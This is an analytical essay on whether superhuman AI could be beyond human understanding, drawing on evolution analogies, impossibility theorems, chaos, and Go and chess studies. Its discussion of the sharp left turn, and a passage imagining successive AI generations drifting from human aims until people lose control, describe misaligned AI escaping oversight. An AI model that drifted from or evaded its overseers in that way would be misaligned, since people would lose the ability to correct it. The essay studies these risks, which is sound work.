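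Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second over a 20-year generation, which gives about 1.2 billion updates for each one that selection makes to the species. In other animals, almost everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies, but humans pass on knowledge through culture. Pope calculates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns survived. AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to recover, because they put most of their computing power into training one large network instead of training billions of small ones and deleting them.

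Pope illustrates this with a car company called EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn almost nothing from these explosions. To repeat evolution's failure, he says, developers would have to build a learner whose goals made no reference to what they wanted, let it do about a billion times as much optimising as the process that designed it, and then leave it unsupervised.

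Pope also rejects the lesson about aims. He argues that each modern person has learned afresh from birth, rather than being an ancient person moved to a new environment. Comparing ancient and modern behaviour therefore compares two rounds of training, and doesn't show how one trained system would behave somewhere new. In a comment on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he confirmed that he objects both to inferring a jump in AI from the human one and to "rescuing" evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI.

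Pope did not rule out fast progress by other routes, such as AIs that do AI research or gather their own data. A commenter on his post suggested another route, in which somebody gets language models to learn stably on their own, and doubted that this change would be as gradual or as easy to manage as Pope expected. Pope's account also depends on which part of culture made the difference. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) cites Jan Kulveit's point that researchers disagree about whether it was language, accurate imitation or new kinds of social organisation.

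*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses the idea of "slack" to try to reconcile the views of Soares, Pope and Byrnes. Slack is how far a learning system can develop before its training process corrects it. Evolution left brains an enormous amount of slack because each lifetime gave it only one noisy result. Training that corrects every answer a language model gives leaves much less. One reader replied that slack would not settle the dispute, because Pope's side might concede if there turned out to be a lot of it, but Soares's side doubts that humanity could or would make good use of a system with only a little.

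Closer control over how a mind is shaped need not bring more understanding of it. A teacher who marks every answer can teach a pupil to get the sums right without finding out how the pupil does them. Pope's own argument allows for this kind of ignorance. He expects most methods of shaping an AI's behaviour to keep working when the design changes, except those that depend on a network's internal structure. He notes that image networks and text networks have needed different techniques.

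If each new design has to be studied almost from the beginning, developers' understanding may always lag behind what they build. Yudkowsky went further and suggested that two AI designs could be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least share the enzyme ATP synthase. One of his readers objected that a shared part is little evidence of overall similarity, since every English document contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a Russian play.

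### Genes that shaped what they could not understand

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller makes nearly the opposite comparison, treating animal brains as superintelligences compared with the genes that help build them. Genes are slow and perceive nothing, while a brain can detect a predator and make the animal run. Even so, most animals want food, safety and mates, which is roughly what will get their genes copied. Miller acknowledges that genes have no desires, but biologists find it useful to describe them as though they did.

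He explains how this can work with a computer experiment that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. They simulated creatures in a small world with food, obstacles and carnivores. Each creature had an action network, which chose what it did, and a judging network, which evaluated how well things were going and so trained the action network. Simulated genes fixed the judging network for life but set only the starting point of the action network. In the early generations the judging networks were terrible, so a creature might learn to run towards carnivores. Creatures with better judgement left more offspring, and after many generations their descendants quickly learned to behave sensibly.

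Selection therefore shaped the aims of these creatures without understanding their networks, and Miller thinks it did the same for animals over the past 540 million years. This is a counterexample to the idea that a maker must understand a mind to influence what it wants. But people could not safely copy this method. By Miller's account, it took quadrillions of animals, many of which died because they had learned to want the wrong things, and most vertebrate species go extinct within a million years. The animals alive today are the successes. He concludes that people should be very cautious about AI.

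Jacob Cannell (2023) is more optimistic in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He argues that if intelligence usually worked against the spread of a species' genes, the past would contain intelligent species that suddenly died out, perhaps dinosaurs or elephants that left ruined cities. There are no such ruins, and human intelligence has led to far more copies of human genes. But it's too early to call the result a success, because birth rates in most countries are now below the roughly 2.1 children per woman that keep a population steady and, as Byrnes notes, technology is still changing how people live.

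The answer also depends on how we describe what evolution selected for. Simplicia points out that people say farmers breed cows for milk, though they could equally say farmers breed cows for fitness, since the cows that give the most milk have the most calves. By the same standard, we could say that nature selected humans for finding mates, hunting, making friends and avoiding disease. People still want most of those things, so their aims look much closer to that target than to maximizing the number of copies of a gene.

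### Fish and ants

In a discussion of Miller's ideas, one participant imagined our fish ancestors hundreds of millions of years ago. Each generation had slightly smarter descendants, and each could have said it had passed on its aims to the next. But the first fish would hardly have approved of the result, which includes people who care about religion, national prestige and stopping children from hearing swear words. Similarly, he thought people might control the first generation of AIs, which might control the second, but he doubted that the last would care much about what people want.

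The comparison shows how small losses add up. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of its predecessor's aims, and lost aims are never recovered, less than 1 per cent is left after 500 generations. Understanding could fade in the same way, so that the first generation could not understand the last even though each could understand the next. But fish could not write anything down or check on their descendants. People could keep earlier AIs running and ask them about later ones, though they would then depend on a long chain of explanations.

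Miller replied that the fish comparison omits all the lineages that died out, and that new kinds of AI might be just as fragile. That is a reason to doubt that any line of AIs would last long enough to drift so far, but such fragility wouldn't help people understand one that did.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives the lesser minds as much control as he can by assuming that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He tells the story through imagined human memoirs. In one, humans only do jobs that ants can recognise, such as building bridges and killing anteaters, so they don't know what to do when a disease strikes. In another, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed the animals on farms and release them next to ant colonies. In a third, humans study the disease but may only give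 the ants information, and nobody can explain infection to an ant.

Even when the humans are free to act for the ants' good, they must decide what an ant would want if it understood physics. They set up a council to decide, and its members disagree. Conitzer argues that makers may be unable to give sensible instructions to a mind whose options they cannot conceive of, even if it obeys them perfectly. Solving every technical difficulty in controlling an AI's aims would not remove this problem.

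Conitzer admits that the comparison is imperfect, since ants did not make humans and both evolved. Ants at least have something like interests, which makes them better stand-ins for people than natural selection. But their predicament depends on his assumption that they could never understand an anteater farm, however patiently a human explained it. He doesn't argue that people would be equally helpless, and he suspects that many researchers who hope to control superintelligent AI are picturing a much smaller gap than the one between ants and humans.

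## Whether limits of time and memory make a mind incomprehensible

Conitzer's ants could not follow a human's explanation of infection, however long it was. People can follow many explanations, but their time and memory are limited. Some computer scientists argue that these limits are enough to put a powerful AI beyond human understanding, even if it uses only concepts that people can form.

The scale of the problem is easy to calculate for a language model, which produces text in tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and uses all of them for each token. It does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹ operations in total. A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so a person who did one operation a second without sleeping would need

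2 × 10¹¹ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷) ≈ 6,300 years

for a single token. That is longer than people have had writing. An answer of 400 tokens would take her about 2.5 million years.

For the arithmetic alone, this limit is a matter of degree. If all 8 billion people alive could share the work perfectly, they would finish a token in 25 seconds. The limit is also one of degree by Vlerick and Boudry's standard, since a machine that would merely take too long to study is not closed to human minds. But the 8 billion would understand no more than the man in the Chinese room, who follows every instruction and understands nothing. Whether anyone could understand the model depends on whether there is a much shorter account of what it is doing. There are several formal arguments that for some minds no such account exists.

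### Complete accuracy

Yampolskiy (2019) defines two limits in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. Unexplainability means that certain decisions of an intelligent system cannot be explained in a way that is both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for certain decisions, no human can completely understand a 100 per cent accurate explanation.

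Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages after weighing 100 facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all 100 facts and every number in the network, and would be useless to anyone. The bank could mention just the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. He concludes that people have to choose between accuracy and understanding.

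The demand for complete accuracy makes this result too easy to reach. It already applies to a small network in a bank and to ordinary software, so it doesn't distinguish superintelligence from much simpler systems. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no branches has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible paths, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet programmers maintain much larger programs.

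An explanation can also be completely accurate about a narrower question. If an applicant asks whether she would have got the mortgage with £5,000 more income, the bank can change that figure, run the network again and give her an exact one-word answer. In one of Yampolskiy's own examples, the explanation for a chess engine's queen sacrifice is that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. A good player could follow this explanation, and it would fully prove that the sacrifice wins, although it leaves out how the engine found the move.

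Yampolskiy can reply that some proofs are too long for anyone to survey. For example, a forced win might take 500 moves and have no simpler explanation. This is possible, and it is a better argument than the one about mortgages. His worry about the 98 missing facts is also fair, because one of them may have decided the case.

His other arguments are weaker. He predicts a barrier at concepts that need an IQ above 250, because nobody has scored that high. But IQ scores compare people with each other. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, which fewer than one person in 10²³ would reach, so the absence of such scores is not evidence about which concepts people can learn. He also compares explanations to proofs and cites Gödel's theorem that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given formal system. But a machine reaches a decision in a finite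 number of steps, and a record of those steps exists whether or not anyone can prove that the decision was right.

Yampolskiy concedes Egan and Aaronson's main point, that people given infinite time belong to the same class of machine as a superintelligence. But he compares people to simple automata that cannot do what more powerful machines can, and claims that in practice they would fail to understand one.

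### More states than a person has

Yampolskiy also argues that no human could ever fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has a finite number of states and those minds have far more. A memory of *n* bits can be in 2ⁿ different states, so three bits have eight states and four bits have sixteen. If someone uses the states of a three-bit memory to represent those of a four-bit memory, at least two of the sixteen must share a representation, and she cannot tell them apart. Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole principle, because ten pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only nine.

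The counting proves only that a small memory cannot hold a separate representation of every state of a larger one. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so it has 2 to the power of 137 billion possible memory states. An engineer can understand how the laptop works without having a separate thought for each state. Similarly, a child who learns to add can add pairs of numbers she has never seen, without storing all the sums.

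If understanding a mind required a separate representation of each of its states, people could not understand each other either. A person would need all her memory to represent every state of a mind the same size as hers, leaving none for thinking about it. Written notes would help her store the states, but she still could not hold them all in mind.

If a person confuses two states of a larger mind, it matters when those states lead to different actions and the person needs to know which to expect, but not when the mind behaves the same way in both. The pigeonhole argument would therefore be a serious problem for understanding a mind whose behaviour depended on its exact state without any orderly pattern. We can't tell whether a mind is like that by counting its states.

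### Short descriptions

The description length of a string of symbols, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is one way to measure how ordered the string is. A million ones in a row have a short description, and so do the first million digits of pi, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

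This follows from another count. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but the number of possible descriptions shorter than *n* bits is only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1

At least one string therefore has no description shorter than itself. Fewer than one string in 500 has a description at least ten bits shorter, and fewer than one in 500,000 has one at least twenty bits shorter, however long the strings are.

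Yampolskiy applies this to AI by treating an explanation as a compressed version of the system and its data. He argues that since some strings cannot be compressed without losing information, some decisions cannot be explained. But a typical long string is noise, whereas training selects a network because it responds to regularities in its data. He also requires an explanation to keep only the information relevant to the decision, and the counting argument doesn't show how much of a mind is relevant to a given decision.

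Description length is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. Some Go programs learn entirely by playing against themselves, starting from the rules. The millions of games and the finished network may have a fairly short description, consisting of the training program, the rules and the random numbers it started with. Anyone whose computer repeated the calculations exactly could recreate the network from these, but nobody would learn why the network prefers one move to another by reading them. Yampolskiy himself quotes researchers who point out that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information in something, not how hard it is to understand.

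There is also no general method for finding the shortest description of a string, so if people study a network for years and find no simple account of it, they may have missed one.

### A bottle of air

Physicists understand some enormous systems by ignoring almost everything about them. A four-litre bottle of air at room temperature contains about 10²³ molecules. Recording the position and speed of each would take six numbers per molecule, and at one number a second the job would last more than a million times the age of the universe. Yet anyone can calculate the pressure from three quantities:

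*p* = *NkT* / *V*

Here *N* is the number of molecules, *T* is the temperature, *V* is the volume of the bottle and *k* is a constant of nature. The formula works because pressure comes from a vast number of collisions, in which the differences between molecules almost cancel out. The random part of a sum of *N* independent contributions is typically about 1/√*N* of the total, or about three parts in a trillion for the bottle.

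The bottle shows that people can understand something with far more states than they have. But the formula works only for questions that don't depend on the details, so nobody can use it to find out where a particular molecule will be in a minute.

A mind may have similar summaries, such as the aim that let Yudkowsky predict where his friend's car would end up. Unlike molecules, though, the parts of a mind may not be nearly interchangeable. Changing one instruction in a computer program can reverse its output. Neural networks are usually less fragile. Developers often round a network's parameters to save memory, and the network behaves much as before. So people can ignore much of the detail in the exact values, but a network with 100 billion parameters still has that many after rounding.

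### A program built to defeat its examiner

The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth proved a theorem about understanding that doesn't depend on size. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) explains it through a game in which two players receive a computer program's text and try to decide whether the program will ever halt. This can be extremely hard. A program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and halt if it finds one. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that such a program never halts.

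One of the players, S, is a piece of software. The other, A, can be a person, a machine or a group, and both can make mistakes. According to the theorem, if A can correctly deduce certain facts about how S answers, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems. To satisfy the condition, A has to be able to:

1. prove, for any program, whether S gives a wrong answer about it
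2. prove what S's answer is, if S gives one and a proof exists
3. prove that whatever S outputs is an attempt to answer the question
4. draw some further conclusions from these facts, each needing at most three simple steps of logic

The proof uses a new program, built from S to defeat S. The new program computes S's answer to whether the new program will halt or run for ever, then does the opposite. If S never answers, the new program waits for ever. So S cannot give the right answer. But A can work out whether S answers and what the answer is, so A can predict what the new program will do and wins the game.

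To apply this to self-knowledge, Charlesworth adds the computer scientist Donald Knuth's assumption that fully understanding something in nature requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Suppose an accurate simulation of a particular woman existed. If she could deduce all these facts about the simulation, she could prove that it lacked an ability she had, so it would not be accurate. If no accurate simulation is possible, Knuth's assumption directly rules out her fully understanding herself. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the assumption is true.

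*Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) explains why Gödel's theorem doesn't establish the same conclusion, though people often use it that way. The theorem applies to formal systems that never contradict themselves. In a standard system, a single contradiction makes it possible to prove every statement, including 0 = 1. People contradict themselves and make large errors; in some experiments, a third of participants gave estimates about 30,000 per cent away from the right answer. The article develops a limit that applies to fallible people and to any finite group of them.

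Both results concern an agent's understanding of itself, but the game also has a consequence for superior machines. If a machine correctly solves every halting problem that its human examiners can solve, the examiners cannot have all the knowledge on the list, because they could then prove that they could beat the machine at something.

This limit is real, but it may be small. The proof uses only the examiners' conclusions about one peculiar program, and they could know a great deal about the machine without reaching those conclusions. The limit also applies when a person studies an exact copy of herself, so it has little to do with the gap between a slug and a human. A group of people faces the same limit when it studies itself, but the theorem doesn't prevent the group from understanding one of its members.

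Other impossibility results depend on similarly strict conditions. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that an AI system cannot combine accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning as they define them. Their definition of accuracy, which few human experts would meet, allows a system to decline to answer but never to make a false claim.

### Rules with no shortcut

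Some processes are hard to predict even for someone who knows everything about how they work. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no general method can find its outcome faster than running it step by step. He discovered many examples in rows of black and white cells that change according to a simple rule.

Rule 30 is one of the best-known cellular automata. The colour of each new cell depends on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. The new cell is black if the cell above and to the left is black, or if at least one of the other two is black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single black cell, the rule soon produces a pattern that looks random. There seems to be no way to find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row without working out the rows before it.

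A child can learn Rule 30 in a few minutes and could explain the colour of any cell she had worked out. So irreducibility limits prediction rather than explanation. It also applies to every mind. A planet-sized brain would still have to work through the rows, though it could do so much faster than a person.

By contrast, the amateur with a second copy of a chess engine can predict the engine's moves but not explain them. A larger mind might be easy to explain and hard to predict, or the reverse, so evidence of one difficulty is not evidence of the other.

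### Ten days of weather

The world outside a mind can also limit prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson give the example of weather forecasts in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place.

Better measurements extend a forecast only a little when its error grows exponentially. If the error doubles every day, instruments a thousand times as precise would add only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Instruments a million times as precise would add about twenty. Quantum physics also limits the precision of any measurement. Heninger and Johnson conclude that even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power could not reliably predict some systems far ahead, possibly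 including human brains.

Chaos limits what can be predicted, which is a different problem from a mind being too complex to explain. Failing to predict next month's weather doesn't make a forecaster incomprehensible. If anything, chaos narrows the gap between small and large minds, because neither can predict past a certain point. But it can make a mind's behaviour unpredictable even to someone who understands that mind perfectly well. A man may know that his neighbour cycles to work when it's dry and takes the bus when it rains, and still not know which she will do three weeks from now.

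Chaotic systems, like the molecules in a bottle, often have predictable averages. People cannot forecast the temperature in London on a particular day next July, but they know that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

Several readers objected that an intelligent agent doesn't have to predict everything. One pointed out that people find ways to cope with whatever weather comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where she can control it. A superintelligence could do the same, so we can't tell from the limits on its foresight how much it could achieve.

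Another reader argued that chaos cannot explain why a mind is good at anything. Human brains let people reach the moon and survive in Antarctica, and he thought there must be an intelligible reason why. He also thought that if chaos contributes anything useful, a random number generator could replace it. This is a strong argument that reliable ability has an explanation, at least in principle, but it doesn't show that the explanation is short enough for a person to follow.

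### What a bigger brain would add

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram (2025) argues that any irreducible process must contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that let us jump ahead without following every step. Brains survive by finding these regularities. Wolfram thinks that concepts and words usually correspond to them, and that science progresses by finding more.

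He believes that almost any system above a low threshold can carry out computations as sophisticated as any other system's, which is close to Egan's view. But he doesn't think this settles the question about minds, because brains don't run arbitrary programs. They take in signals from millions of sensors and reduce them to a few decisions, and a bigger brain can presumably use more regularities.

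A human language has about 30,000 common words. Wolfram notes that even today's neural networks can contain millions of clusters of activity that look like concepts, most of which have no name. He isn't sure they are all useful outside the network they came from, and some may be accidents of how that network compresses its data. A bigger brain might use single words where people need long phrases, much as specialists use jargon. It might also find connections between distant fields that no human knows enough to notice.

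Wolfram expects that such a brain could give us a rough explanation of its thoughts, like the ones people give a five-year-old. There might still be many abstractions that we were "basically blind to", and he compares us to a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and catches only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he thinks people are better placed to understand such a brain than a cat is to understand algebra, because people already have a general theory of computation. He leaves the question open, but expects that people will mostly recognise the parts of larger minds that resemble their own and will need further intellectual progress to appreciate the rest.

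Wolfram's most encouraging evidence comes from nearly half a century of designing a programming language. Some of its constructs act on other operations rather than on data, such as one that applies any given operation over and over. People once found these constructs baffling, but after months or years of practice with particular cases they could use them easily. Wolfram says learning them now takes education, not a bigger brain. He adds that most advanced abstractions don't feel different in structure once he understands them.

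This experience supports the view that training can extend what people understand. But Wolfram can only describe the abstractions he eventually understood, and any that were permanently beyond him would be missing from his sample. He gives a possible example in combinators, a notation from the 1920s in which even addition becomes a string of abstract symbols. Combinators are almost impenetrable to most people, and he suspects they are beyond anything that works like a brain, whatever its size.

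### Seven things at a time

The tightest human limit may be working memory, the information a person can hold and use at once. Wolfram puts it at five or seven "chunks" for an adult. A chunk can be a single digit or something larger that a person has learned to treat as one item. Few people can repeat 106614921789 after hearing it once, but someone who hears it as the dates 1066, 1492 and 1789 has only three things to remember.

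Working memory also limits how deeply people can nest one idea inside another. Most readers stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped", although they know every word. With a pencil, they can match each animal to its verb and see that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse and the mouse escaped. Writing helps with long multiplication in the same way, because each step needs only a few digits and the rest stay on the page. Algebraic notation helps even more, because a single letter can represent any number.

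Chunks can contain other chunks, so a small working memory doesn't directly limit the size of what a person can understand. Suppose every idea in an explanation depends on seven simpler ones, each of those on seven more, and so on. After 13 levels there are

7¹³ ≈ 97 billion

separate pieces, nearly as many as the parameters of the model at the start of this section. If the model had this structure, a person could trace any of its pieces to the main idea in 13 steps without ever thinking about more than eight things at once. She would not have time to visit all the pieces, but she could choose the ones that mattered to her.

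A mind may not divide into parts that people can study separately. In Yampolskiy's mortgage network, if each of the 100 facts raised or lowered the score independently, 100 clerks could study one fact each and combine their results. But the effect of one fact may depend on another. There are 4,950 pairs of facts and 161,700 groups of three, and the network may respond to much larger combinations. Wolfram similarly finds that people cope well with ideas that branch like a tree but badly with structures that loop back on themselves, which require them to follow several lines of thought at once.

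Dividing a problem among specialists likewise helps only if its parts are mostly separate and someone can use each result without redoing the work behind it. If every part depends on every other, no specialist can finish her share alone. Limits of time and memory then become hard to distinguish from a limit on the kind of thing humans can understand, because more people and paper would let the group record the whole mind without giving anyone a piece small enough to understand.

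Even a mind made entirely of understandable pieces could be too large for humans to keep up with. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers imagined an AI that could imitate 10 trillion unusually clever people, each at 100 times human speed. A person could presumably follow any one of them, given enough time. But together they would do as much thinking as 10¹⁵ people at normal speed. If everyone alive tried to follow them, each person would have to keep track of the thoughts of about 125,000 people.

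## What people have learned from systems that outperform them

No existing AI system matches the mind described in the planet-sized brain argument. Chess and Go programs beat every human, but only at board games. Language models cover far more subjects but learn largely from text that people wrote. These systems are therefore only partial evidence, but they can help show how much people can learn from something better than they are, a question the comparisons with animals leave open.

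### Move 37

In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made a move that almost no professional would have considered. Move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players usually make this move on the fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth, which according to traditional teaching gives the opponent too much territory underneath. AlphaGo's network, which had first learned from human games, estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000.

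A commenter on the LessWrong post *what was so great about move 37* described how the match commentators reacted to AlphaGo's move. They suspected a misclick, then said they didn't understand the move, then said such moves were known to be bad, and eventually accepted it. The commenter thought viewers saw experts learning in real time but learned nothing about good Go themselves, because nobody present understood the game at AlphaGo's level.

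AlphaGo won the game. The onlookers had failed to predict the move and could not explain it when they saw it.

Professionals spent the following year studying AlphaGo's games. Google DeepMind (2017), which built the program, quoted the world champion Zhou Ruiyang as saying that players now felt freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore". Lee recalls in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory, but he won one game out of five. He also said that AlphaGo's moves had made him wonder whether the ones he knew were right. Move 37 seems to have been an idea that people could use once they had seen it. It would be better evidence for the planet-sized brain argument if players had copied such moves for years without ever finding a reason for them.

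### Seventy-one years of Go

Players may feel freer without playing any better. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how well they played, using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It considered only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman program, estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the best move it could find. The smaller the difference, the higher the move's quality score.

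The average quality of play hardly changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game. A game's novel move is the first one that produces a sequence missing from all earlier games in the records.

To compare novel moves with others, they fitted this equation, with further adjustments for the player and the move number:

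quality = 0.598 × After − 0.608 × Novel + 0.515 × (After × Novel)

"After" is 1 for moves made after superhuman programs arrived and 0 for earlier ones. "Novel" is 1 for a novel move and 0 for any other. This gives the following scores, relative to ordinary moves in the earlier period:

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

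Before 2016, then, trying something new usually meant playing a worse move. Afterwards, novel moves were almost as good as ordinary ones.

Players might have improved only by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for this. About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60 per cent improved too. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had departed from every known sequence, but moves 21 to 50 also improved. Players also got better at replying to an opponent who had just deviated from KataGo's recommended line, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

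These tests make it unlikely that memorisation explains all of the improvement. The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, and KataGo may favour the style of play that such programs teach. But after 66 years of little change, it would be a strange coincidence if something other than the programs had caused the improvement at that moment.

The study measured how well people played, not whether they could explain the programs' moves. Someone can pick up a good habit without knowing why it works, as children do with grammar. More recent reports suggest this is common. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, a summary of a 2026 feature in MIT Technology Review, reports that professionals now train by copying AI moves as closely as they can, and that their openings have become more alike. The freedom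 Zhou described may have been temporary.

The gap in Go is also fairly small. Lantz's *go lives* describes a three-game match in 2026 in which the Korean player Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move. Three games are not many, but a mind that a person can beat with about one extra move is not nearly as far above us as we are above a sea slug.

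### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) tested understanding more directly, using AlphaZero, a later Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its ideas therefore did not come from people, and in this respect it is a better stand-in for an alien mind than a language model.

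The researchers assumed that each idea corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they could write as a list of numbers, *v*. To find such directions, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for a *v* that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. Here *z*⁺ is the network's activity on the chosen line, *z*⁻ is its activity on a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The idea is therefore at least as strong on the chosen line as on the rejected one. For ideas about avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Of all the directions that passed, they took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, because this tends to remove irrelevant detail.

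The researchers then filtered the candidate ideas. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each idea, and kept the idea only if the program improved on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and kept only ideas that fitted AlphaZero's better. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving less than 1.8 per cent of the original candidates.

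Four grandmasters, all rated above 2600, took part in the human study. They first tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles. They then saw AlphaZero's move and some of its calculations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. A move counted as correct if it was the one AlphaZero chose. The paper gives percentages, from which it is possible to work out the number of puzzles each player solved:

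| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 afterwards.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the area around Black's king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. In one continuation, that weakness lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained what White gained by provoking the pawn. The grandmaster had found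 none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on this idea, but then found two of the four in a new set.

The teaching did not convey another idea, which involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed a similar one afterwards. Schut and colleagues suspect that people prioritize these considerations differently from AlphaZero, for example by bringing the king to safety as soon as possible.

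The study gives limited evidence that people can predict a system's moves and explain them, which are two of the six senses of understanding. All four players received the teaching, so nobody knows how much they would have improved just by practising on difficult puzzles. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

Because of this filtering, we also cannot use the study to estimate what proportion of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn. The researchers chose ideas that another network had learned, and their method could have missed any that did not correspond to a single direction. But the 97.6 per cent they rejected were not all beyond human understanding, since many of the original candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position.

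In a more telling experiment, researchers would try to teach people a random sample of the useful ideas from each of a series of increasingly strong programs. If people learned a smaller share from each stronger program, however good the teaching, this would support the third step of the planet-sized brain argument, that understanding depends on the size of the gap. If the share stayed about the same, it would count against that step.

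### Where superhuman play might stop making sense

David Manheim, who works on risks from AI, suggested that people may be able to follow superhuman chess and Go players because these games have fixed rules and a clear winner. Superintelligence may be bounded in its complexity, or it may grow until people cannot understand what it does, and which is true may depend on the domain. People can watch AlphaZero's chess games and "nod along" because it is still playing the game they know. Cities are also limited by the people who use them, because a city that its residents found unintelligible would be a bad one. But a superintelligent composer might write music that sounded like static, and people might not be able to tell whether it was brilliant or meaningless.

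Gwern Branwen replied that even chess contains things nobody understands, and gave endgame databases as an example. To make one, a computer lists every possible position with only a few pieces left, marks the checkmates, and works backwards to find which positions lead to them. The database allows perfect play, but some of the forced wins take hundreds of moves. Branwen thinks people who feel they understand even a 50-move win of this kind are largely mistaken, because no explanation of it is much shorter than the full set of variations.

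This is a real example of the unsurveyable win that would have helped Yampolskiy's argument. But an endgame database isn't intelligent, and anyone can learn how it works. The difficulty comes from the problem itself, so a planet-sized brain might explain the moves no better than we can.

Manheim likewise replied that exhaustive search is different from intelligence. Even a superintelligence couldn't check every possible virus or nanomachine, so it will miss the best designs too if exhaustive search is the only way to find them. But if it can find them by something like the intuition behind move 37, it may produce many things that people cannot understand. Move 37 doesn't quite support him here, because people were able to use the idea even though they hadn't found it themselves.

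Another participant made the same distinction with a nuclear bomb. Someone from the sixteenth century could perhaps learn how it works from good enough textbooks, but being able to learn this would not have helped sixteenth-century Britain in a war against the modern United States. Manheim objected that the comparison assumes superhuman inventions will be as explainable as a bomb. His objection is fair, and examples of human inventions cannot answer it, because people understood all of those well enough to make them. The evidence for incomprehensibility would be stronger if an invention worked reliably but experts still could not understand it after a superhuman system had done its best to teach them.

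Branwen also pointed out that a chess game played on a computer isn't fully bounded by the rules, because a player could exploit a software fault and win before the opponent had moved a pawn. Yudkowsky's novice could be confident that the chess program would not knock over the board, but only because the program had no way to act outside the game.

### Reading a language model

Language models are a broader test because they aren't limited to a single game. People can read the reasoning and proofs these models write, but the models' internal states are numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced a way to turn some of those states into words. Anthropic makes the Claude models they studied.

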